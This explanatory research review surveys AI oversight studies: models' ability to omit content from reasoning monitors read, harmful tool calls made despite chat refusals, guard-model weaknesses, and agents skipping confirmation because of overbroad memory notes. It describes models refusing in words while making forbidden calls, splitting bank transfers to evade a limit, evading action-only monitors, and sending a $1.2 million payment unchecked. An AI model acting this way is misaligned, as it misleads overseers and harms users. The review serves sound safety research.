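Researchers measure a model's control over its written reasoning by telling it to leave something out, or to write the reasoning in a particular style, and checking whether it complies. Low control is reassuring because a model that can't leave something out when told to probably can't hide it from a monitor either.

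In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models did surprisingly badly on such tests. Among openly released models, larger ones had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, and training on text from other models can each increase control. Both results may be right because post-training covers many methods, but developers can no longer assume that more of it will keep control low.

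AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content. They still had trouble sustaining this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reports. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often they omit content in ordinary use.

Developers may also fail to notice a change in a model's control over its reasoning because they have no test for it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that revealed it did not yet exist. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says more generally that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could be lost unnoticed.

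### What else monitors could use

Written reasoning remains valuable despite these changes. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the research literature. They concluded that written reasoning was the most informative signal available to monitors, and that current oversight methods largely worked well. They also identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and judged that it probably would without intervention.

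Monitors could instead watch only what a system does. This works best when an action is plainly harmful, such as an agent copying a company's passwords to an outside server, and less well when the harm depends on the action's purpose, as with the deleted test. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough if developers could also block or reverse suspicious ones.

AISI's December results give some reason for doubt. In a simulated test, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions, but the monitor still caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

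Another option is to examine the numerical activity inside the model, as some of OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-6 Astra do. Developers have begun to use simple versions of these methods in products, but Taylor and colleagues judged in May that the more advanced ones were too immature to make up for a loss elsewhere. AISI similarly concluded in December that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. It found monitoring still useful but saw no sign that the decline would reverse on its own.

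Developers may be able to restore some of what training removes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much information it gives about the model's output. The measure is *mutual information*:

information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If its reasoning always shows which answer is coming, reading it removes all the uncertainty, which is one bit. Reasoning that looks the same in both cases provides no information about the answer.

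This method grades the reasoning, which Google and OpenAI try to avoid. But it doesn't use a monitor's verdicts or labels for bad behaviour, so the model gains nothing directly by hiding an admission from a monitor. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable, including one trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models they hadn't altered this way, the training also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses. A reward for predicting the output may still miss a motive that doesn't change the output, such as an agent's reason for deleting a test it would have deleted anyway.

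## Does a refusal learned in chat carry over to tool calls?

Refusals learned in chat only partly carry over to tool calls. Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation often carry it out when they have a tool for it, and sometimes they write a refusal and make the call in the same turn. The drop in refusals varies widely between models, and a model's refusal rate in chat doesn't predict it well.

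### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test, for which they wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request appears in the three forms described earlier (chat, tools, and tools with pressure), so the harmful prompts form 384 matched sets of three.

Each field has five tools, such as one that retrieves a patient's record and one that changes a student's grade. The researchers defined one forbidden action for each tool, 20 in all, and wrote code to detect it. The code flags any call to the patient record tool that switches on the setting to include protected health information. Other checks look for a missing approval, private data in a search, or words such as "bypass". The code flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, depending on the model. It examines each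 call separately, so it would miss harm that builds up over several harmless calls.

The main measure is *conditioned divergence*:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B was only slightly less likely to make an unsafe tool call if it had refused the request in chat. It refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and ordinary wording, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those, a conditioned divergence of 52%, compared with about 59 of the roughly 95 requests it had answered in chat, or 62%.

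| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence, ordinary wording | Conditioned divergence, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Pressure clearly increased the divergence only for Qwen and Mistral, and most of their divergence was already present with ordinary wording. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety because it called tools less often in general, on 40% of harmless requests compared with 83% for Llama. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Chance variation between runs may also explain part of the smallest figures, but it can hardly explain Qwen's 52%.

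A safety reminder in the system prompt helped some models more than others. With ordinary wording, it lowered conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama, and from 63% to 39% in Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral.

### Does the wording explain the difference?

Gupta and colleagues changed both the setting and the wording of each request, so they can't attribute the divergence to the tools alone. Their tool prompts often tell the model to use a particular tool, and models may comply with an order more often than with a question, whether or not the tool exists.

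Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models requests from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. Each request was worded identically in plain chat and in a setting with tools and an instruction to use them. All eight models refused less often in the tool setting, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B's from 93.5% to 78.0%.

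In their intermediate setting, the models could see the tools but were told to reply in ordinary conversation. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate had already dropped there to between 40% and 55%, depending on the system prompt. Telling the models to act lowered refusals further. Qwen3-32B's rate, for example, fell from 73.0% with the tools merely visible to 29.5%. Wording may still have inflated the figures from Gupta and colleagues, but it doesn't account for the effect.

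Even in an otherwise ordinary task, a model can follow a rule in chat but break it when given a tool. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. They gave two models the same prompts and rules, with and without a transfer tool. In one example, a model declined to move $2,000 because of the limit when it had no tool, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had one.

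Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of the plainest scenarios and in 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice without tools in up to 18% of scenarios, depending on the type of scenario. With tools, it attempted no forbidden transfers in the plainest scenarios but did so in 76% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Because a model without tools can't make a transfer, the experiment compares the advice models wrote with the actions they attempted. Both models were also old by 2026.

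### What changes inside the model

One possible explanation is that tools weaken whatever produces a refusal inside the model. Gupta and colleagues tested this with a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They recorded the model's internal numbers just before it began to reply, averaged them over harmful chat requests, and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

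A new request's position along this direction gives a single score, which should be high when the model is likely to refuse. With tools present, the average score for harmful requests fell in four of the five models, all except Llama. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the lower score 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether this correlation is causal, the researchers reset the score in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run and let the model continue. If the weaker signal were the whole cause, the unsafe calls should have disappeared. Only 24% did in Qwen, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command R and 13% in Llama. In Gemma 90% did, though it had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most cases where the unsafe call disappeared, the model made no call at all instead of a safe one. Of the calls the models still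 made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The score seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than whether that call is safe.

Refusal may also depend on other directions, or on other layers and points in the text that the reset did not change. It is also questionable whether the direction represents refusal in Qwen and Gemma. Removing it should make a model refuse less, as it did in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but refusals in chat rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma.

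Pushing the score higher than its chat value can reduce unsafe calls further, but it also disrupts ordinary work. The largest push that left Qwen's output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. In Mistral, a mild push cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing tool use on harmless requests.

The models still seem to recognize the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from a model's internal state whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. But at the same apparent level of harm, models refused less often when they had tools, as if the threshold for refusing had risen.

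The format developers use to describe tools may be a large part of the reason. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests in chat and 3% of the same requests when acting as an agent. An agent's context adds a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and a specification of each tool. The specifications are normally written in JSON, a structured notation meant for software.

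Pan and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured how well a refusal direction taken from chat separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the model reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
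| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Specifications in JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool specifications caused most of the drop in score. Rewriting them as plain text reversed much of it, but replacing their words with nonsense while keeping the format hardly helped. A chat prompt padded to a similar length still scored 0.867 to 0.916, so length was not the cause. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate the format with taking action.

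Tests of the models' internal states also gave evidence that the format affects behaviour. Pushing Llama's internal state in the opposite direction to the change that the format produces raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful calls from 95% to 45%. Doubling the push turned 77.5% of the output into gibberish. All three models in these tests are small, so the format may matter less in larger ones.

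### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model's written answer can also contradict its own tool call. In one run by Gupta and colleagues, a user asked Gemma to "quietly" pull a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not, cited privacy law, and asked for a patient number. Someone who read only this reply would have counted it as a refusal, but in the same turn Gemma called the record tool with an invented patient number and protected health information switched on.

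In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured how often models refuse in writing but make the tool call anyway. They gave seven open models the address of a web page, a tool to fetch it, and a request to use the page for something harmful. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their tool calls. The share ranged from none for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

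Fetching a public page does little harm in itself, so these contradictions are less serious than Gemma's. But after fetching the page, the models gave harmful answers 74.5% of the time, averaged across models. Checking only the calls would also have missed most of Mistral-7B's harmful answers, because the model fetched the page for just 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to another 60% without fetching it.

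Refusal did have some effect on the calls. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of harmful requests, compared with 95% to 100% of requests for a harmless summary of the same page.

Larger commercial models have shown the same contradiction. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 in 17,420 runs across six regulated fields. Even with a safety reminder in the system prompt, models refused in writing but made a forbidden tool call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the system prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in writing (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs where it refused. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used wording designed to get past refusals.

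Cartagena and Teixeira judged the last message, which a model writes after its tool calls are over. In some of these runs, the model may have looked up private records and then refused to share them. That still breaks a rule about who may open the records, but it is a different failure from saying it won't look them up and then doing so.

Claude's better results also came mostly from avoiding tools. Under the ordinary system prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80% of the harmful scenarios, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it made no call of any kind in 74% of the harmful scenarios. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Software that blocked forbidden calls kept much of the private data out of the answers, though the models attempted those calls about as often as they did without it.

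### When the tools themselves are harmless

The tools in these experiments could take harmful actions or fetch material for them. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) instead studied tools that only help a model examine an image, for example by zooming in or reading text. A typical request includes a picture of a pickpocket and asks how to do the same. The harm is entirely in the written answer, so refusal should work as it does in chat.

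Refusal worked slightly less well. Across 11 models and three test sets, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, from about 32% to 38%. The share rose for every model, with increases ranging from 2.3 points in GPT-5.4 to 12.6 in GLM-5V-Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.8% to 25.5%. Google's ready-made image agent for Gemini 3 Flash had a larger increase, from 33.1% to 48.2%.

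Takehi and colleagues also tested whether the prompt's wording mattered. In five commercial models, the tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with a short prompt and 4.2 with a longer, structured one, while changing the prompt alone changed the rate by at most half a point. The content of the tools' output didn't matter much either. The failure rate was 34.2% with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image and 34.0% with a real one.

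One suspected cause of the failures is that a harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Failures became more common with each additional call, but a model that is already going to help may also make more calls. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average, which is stronger evidence for this explanation. These results cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether tools also make models less likely to refuse harmless ones.

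### Repairing the refusal

Developers can put a separate classifier in front of the tools, but they can also try to restore the model's own refusals. Pan and colleagues built SafeKeep, which first shows the model a plain-text description of its tools and asks whether the request is safe. The usual agent, with the normal tool specifications, takes over only if the model judges the request safe. SafeKeep needs no training, but it adds a step to every request.

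On AgentHarm, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate of four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same two-step procedure with the specifications left in JSON reached only 45.0%, which supports the idea that the format matters. Overall accuracy rose from 60.9% to 79.6%, but since the test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, these averages imply that correct handling of harmless tasks fell from about 98% to 89%.

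Training on written refusals can also change tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. None of these examples included a tool call. The fetch rate for harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests, but Llama also still fetched it for about half of the harmful ones.

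The same training damaged the other four models. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began repeating fragments of tool calls. Llama-3.2-3B's use of the tool for harmless requests fell to 80.7%. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once with one set of settings, so more careful training might avoid some of this damage.

Developers can instead make refusal one of the actions an agent chooses between. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a Microsoft Research method in which the agent plans a step, may write out a safety check, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool that ends the task. The researchers trained three open models with reinforcement learning. A judge model compared pairs of complete runs and picked the safer one, so an agent that refused at once could get a higher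 reward than one that stopped halfway through a harmful task. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the procedure and the refusal tool without the training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no training) | 0%, 92% | 0%, 19% |
| GPT-5 (no training) | 0%, 91% | 0%, 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 87% | 13%, 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86%, 89% | 13%, 23% |
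| Phi-4 | 94%, 88% | 43%, 19% |

The zeros for the GPT models probably reflect the lack of a refusal tool more than a willingness to carry out any request. GPT-5's harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.11 before the change and 0.06 after it. GPT-4o improved more, from 0.31 to 0.07. But the change also led both models to refuse about a fifth or a quarter of the harmless tasks.

Among the trained models, Qwen2.5-7B improved the most in safety. Its harm score halved from 0.18 to 0.09, though on a separate security test it completed 84% of harmless tasks, down from 90%. It also wrote about 50% more text per turn on harmless tasks. Phi-4 refused far too often before training. Training made it more useful but slightly less safe, and its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

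The written safety check seems to increase refusals in some models. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal tool but without the check, it refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% with the check. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a check on only 0.1% of its turns after training, so its small gain in refusals must have come from something else in the training.

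## Do separate guard models still work when a system calls tools and retrieves documents?

Guard models are less reliable on tool calls, retrieved documents and written reasoning than on the short chat exchanges that make up most of their training. Some miss most of the harmful material, while others flag most of the harmless material. A new kind of text generally reduces their accuracy more than a larger amount of familiar text does, but training them on the new kind can restore much of that accuracy.

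### What a guard model reads

Developers usually make a guard model by further training an ordinary language model on examples labelled safe or unsafe. *ToolSafe* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with pioneering this approach for prompts and responses. The guard typically reads a definition of unsafe content followed by the text it must judge. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, reads a one-paragraph policy, a list of 27 categories, the user's prompt and the response. Its policy counts refusals and academic discussion as safe, but counts a response as unsafe if it refuses first and then helps with something harmful. The guard calculates the probability that the text is unsafe, whereas some other guards write out a label.

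A guard trained only on chat may not detect harm in a tool call, because the call may contain no harmful words. For example, sending a secret key to a weather service is a leak, but to detect it the guard has to compare the call with the tool's description and infer that a forecast doesn't require a key. The call may also be one line in a long record of settings and results.

### Records of tool calls

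In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on records of multi-step tool use. They started with successful runs by five models on a public set of tool-use tasks. A program then introduced a fault into each run, such as a leaked key or hostile instructions in a tool's output, and cut the record off at that point. Each model had to judge the faulty action before it took effect. The test has 12 types of fault, with about 90 records of each, and unaltered runs to measure false alarms.

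Because a program inserted the faults, the researchers knew where each one was without relying on another model's judgement. They first had the guards classify each record as safe or unsafe, then repeated the test with definitions of the risks. The published averages for faulty records appear to include harmless records, so the figures below average only the 12 fault types.

| Guard | Faulty records flagged, no definitions | Harmless records flagged, no definitions | Faulty records flagged, with definitions | Harmless records flagged, with definitions |
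|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 13.6% | 2.5% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 7.1% | 1.3% | 29.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 3.9% | 1.2% | not given | not given |
| Google Cloud's guard | 91.2% | 80.0% | not given | not given |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.6% | 34.8% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.1% | 83.0% | 65.1% | 50.0% |

Without definitions, the three open guards at the top let nearly everything through. Google's guard and GPT-5 mini caught most of the faults but would also have stopped most ordinary work. With definitions, GPT-5 mini flagged a smaller share of both faulty and harmless records on average, and Granite Guardian flagged a larger share of both, but neither became accurate.

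The scores are low partly because some of the 12 fault types are closer to poor engineering than to harm. A guard trained on chat would not be expected to flag a tool description that omits a data type, for example. But Llama Guard 3 also missed serious problems. Without definitions, it caught every leak of a user's personal information but only 35% of leaked keys and less than 4% of the hostile instructions.

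Some models did much better when asked to name the kind of risk instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. With definitions, Qwen3-14B flagged 90% of harmless records when it had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", but only 16% when it could choose between "benign" and four kinds of risk. With the longer list, it still named the right kind of risk for 83% of the faulty records. The same change raised gpt-oss-120b's false alarm rate from 43% to 59%, so developers can't assume that it will help their own guard.

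Models that did well on these records also tended to handle structured data well. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with a test of finding errors in text based on structured data and 0.63 with a coding test, but only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. Larger models in the Qwen3 family did not consistently do better than smaller ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is reading formats such as JSON, which Pan and colleagues found also weakens a model's own refusals. The correlations can't establish that conclusion, but they suggest that a guard's score on jailbreaks is a poor guide to how it will handle tool calls.

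On average, accuracy stayed about the same as records grew to 22,000 characters, and it was higher for records with at least 15 steps than for those with 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that tool descriptions dominate short records, while longer ones contain more of the agent's behaviour to judge.

However, an average can hide a guard that performs badly. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened agent transcripts from 2 turns to 64 and tested seven models as monitors. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did little better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. Developers therefore need to test a guard at the session lengths their product produces.

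### Retrieved documents

In a system that retrieves documents, the developer can send the guard model either the user's question alone or the question with the retrieved documents. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice affects the guard's verdict. They collected 6,795 harmful questions, found five Wikipedia passages for each, and compared the guards' verdicts with and without the passages. The passages were harmless, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

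The five guards were three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards. On average, they changed their verdict on 10.9% of the questions. In about 72% of those changes, the guard missed a harmful question it had caught before. Llama Guard 4 was the worst affected, changing 24% of its verdicts. About nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong, which implies that its miss rate on harmful questions rose by roughly 19 percentage points.

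The researchers also tested the guards on answers, keeping each answer the same and changing only whether the guard received the documents behind it. Verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases on average. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. The guards ranked differently than in the first test, with gpt-oss-20b falling from second most stable on questions to least stable on answers.

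Harmless documents seem to make a text look safer to guards. On 1,569 harmless questions chosen because they sound harmful, guards changed about 14% of their verdicts with documents added, but only a third of those changes were for the worse, so false alarms fell overall. A developer who measured only false alarms would conclude that adding documents had improved the guard, even though it was missing more harm.

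Adding a single document caused most of the verdict changes, and going from one to ten caused few more in most guards. Irrelevant documents also changed verdicts, less often than relevant ones in some guards and more often in others.

The effect on a guard also depends on which main model wrote the answers. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the fewest changes in Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the most in gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the main model may therefore alter how well a guard works, even if the guard stays the same.

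She and colleagues tried two simple repairs. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort cut its changes by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced changes in three of the five guards on questions and in all five on answers, but on questions a larger share of the changes were for the worse in four of the five. Developers could also leave the documents out of the guard's input, much as Claude Code does with tool results. This would prevent these changes, but the guard could no longer detect problems in the documents.

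### Written reasoning

Monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of its intentions, while a guard model checks whether the reasoning itself contains harmful material that users might see. Studies of guards on such text usually report an *F1 score*, which combines two shares:

precision = unsafe texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged

recall = unsafe texts flagged ÷ all unsafe texts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

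*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tested six moderation tools on 800 answers and 800 pieces of reasoning, with three human experts labelling each one. In the published results for three reasoning models, every tool scored lower on reasoning than on answers. The drop ranged from 0.2 points for Llama Guard 3 on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 35.2 points for the original Llama Guard on Grok-3. The researchers found that reasoning was longer than answers and included more second thoughts, and that a safe conclusion could cause a tool to miss harmful steps before it.

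Newer guards do better, but reasoning is still the hardest text for most of them to classify. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards and found average F1 scores of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on reasoning. The best guard on reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.7% of the unsafe reasoning and flagged 15.8% of the safe reasoning, compared with 10.6% and 14.8% for answers. Other guards were much less balanced. Llama Guard 4 mostly missed harmful text, and Google's ShieldGemma mostly blocked safe text.

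These figures don't exactly reflect ordinary use, because many of the prompts included attacks and some of the reasoning came from models whose refusals had been disabled. All 18 guards scored higher on Chinese reasoning than on English, which shows that they can cope with a change of language, at least between those two.

At least one guard model still works on long reasoning. *SafeChain* (2025) compared four ways of judging six reasoning models' responses to 60 harmful requests. Llama Guard scored highest on every measure, reaching 88.2% on one. Results seem to depend heavily on the material being judged and on what counts as unsafe.

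Training on reasoning also helps. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,000 labelled pieces of reasoning, and it reached an F1 score of 91.8%, 35.6 points above Llama Guard 4. The result is more convincing because their test included reasoning from models they had not used in training. But the test also used the definitions of harm their model had learned, which gave their model an advantage.

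### Answers that are still being written

Many products show an answer while the model is still writing it, but *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that most guards in use inspect only finished text. Such a guard either delays the answer or checks it after the user may already have read harmful material. Some developers therefore run the same guard repeatedly on the unfinished answer.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how checking unfinished answers affects a guard's accuracy. They trained four classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on both complete and unfinished ones. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it saw them whole and 36.8% when it checked them as they were generated. The share of harmful answers it missed fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. The other three wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of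 harmless answers when they saw the whole text and 9% to 21% when they checked it as it was generated.

Repeated checking gives a guard many more chances to raise a false alarm, and an unfinished sentence can be easy to misread. The researchers stopped an answer only after a set number of alarms, from one to ten depending on the classifier, but this did not solve the problem.

Training a guard on unfinished text can help it catch harmful answers early. Researchers labelled individual words in 29,000 answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter guard to judge each word as it arrived. The guard wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. On average, it read 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so accuracy may be lower in a real product.

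The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that labels every token as the main model produces it. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks each sentence. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones.

### Guards designed for tool calls

Besides blocking a tool call, a guard can send the agent an explanation of the problem and let it try again. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. About two thirds were ordinary tasks, and the rest added a complication, such as missing data, an error message or a prompt injection. The study ran six models on three agent-building platforms, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara. Even the best combination of model and platform completed only about three quarters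 of the tasks correctly.

The researchers then added three checks, all run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, in LlamaIndex only. Before each tool call, the checks used the conversation, the available tools and the proposed call to look for invalid arguments, a required tool that the agent had skipped, and calls that were irrelevant or wasteful. If a check failed, the agent received an explanation and could try again up to twice before the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

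The checks raised the six models' scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points over no defence. The paper's introduction describes these as gains over safety instructions in the system prompt, but the baseline in the detailed results is no defence. The instructions alone raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, so the gain from the checks was only 2.2 points larger. For Claude Opus 4.5, the instructions added just 0.4 points, and the gain from the checks was 5.3 points larger.

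With Opus 4.5, the checks fixed 30 of the 151 tasks that the agent had failed (19.9%) and caused failures in 2 of the 429 it had completed correctly (0.5%). Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this result, because it would probably have caused more than two such failures.

The 0.5% can't be compared with the false alarm rates in TraceSafe because it counts spoiled tasks, not mistaken objections. If a check wrongly objects to a call and the agent completes the task on its next attempt, the mistake wastes time and money but isn't counted. The checks targeted tool-use errors more than harmful requests. Naik and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5 to generate the scenarios and score the results, so the checks and the scorer may miss some of the same errors. The scorer agreed with human reviewers on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

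## Can memories of harmless sessions make an assistant less safe?

Memories of harmless sessions can make an assistant much less safe, at least in simulated tests. The assistant remembers an instruction that the user meant only for a minor chore and follows it in a serious task where it doesn't apply. Compaction can cause the opposite problem by losing an instruction that the user still needs. The effect of memory varies greatly between models, and the tests don't show how often it harms safety for real users.

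### From a minor chore to a payment run

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or emptying a scratch folder. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

The researchers then opened a new session, placed the note before the user's request, and gave the agent a high-stakes task. The agent could act immediately or first do a check that would reveal a problem. In 200 scenarios the check meant asking the user, and in another 100 the agent could do it alone. On a ten-point scale of stakes, a judge model gave the chores a median rating of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. The system prompt told the agent to be careful with risky or irreversible actions, so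 the experiment measured whether memory weakens a safeguard already in place.

In one example, a user let Sonnet 4.6 delete benchmark results without checking first. Sonnet wrote in its note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In the later session, the user asked it to apply the month's payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. Sonnet applied the settings without checking first in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

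Depending on the kind of task, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs with notes, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without memory, both models skipped it in less than 1% of runs. The researchers also tried loading the chore's raw transcript instead of the note. The table shows the share of unsafe actions in the 200 scenarios where the agent should have asked the user, half about coding and half about everyday life.

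| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Self-written note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Notes from coding chores reduced safety about as much in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, as in coding. The newer Sonnet and Opus models were less affected than their predecessors, and Fable 5 was hardly affected.

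In another version, the user only added "you should prioritize speed here" to the request for the chore, without waiving confirmation. Of the 575 notes the models wrote afterwards, 32 tied this priority to the chore. With such notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 51% to 72% of runs.

### Broad notes and broad readings

An agent can go wrong when it writes a note or when it acts on one. To separate these errors, Liang and colleagues define the *scope* of a behaviour as the set of situations it covers:

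sc(H) = situations in which the original session H justifies the behaviour

sc(m) = situations that the memory m covers as written

*Write-time overgeneralisation* means that sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). *Read-time overgeneralisation* means that the agent applies a memory in a situation outside sc(m). A raw transcript records the session itself, so its scope equals sc(H), and any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it.

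Their minimal example has two possible notes about a session in context c₀, where acting without asking was fine:

full note = (act without asking, in c₀)

short note = (act without asking, in any context)

An agent that follows the full note exactly does no harm. If acting without asking is harmful in every context except c₀, an agent that follows the short note exactly does harm in all the others. For example, if 60 of its next 100 tasks are in c₀, it takes 40 harmful actions. Both notes record the same action, which is still correct in its original context, so the harm comes entirely from the missing condition.

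Real agents made both errors. Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions rose from 0.5% to 33.4% with transcripts alone, so an accurate record doesn't prevent the problem. Notes usually did more harm than transcripts, but in tasks where the agent applied a batch of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 was unsafe about 83% of the time with either notes or transcripts. The researchers can't tell why, because these tasks differ from the others in several ways.

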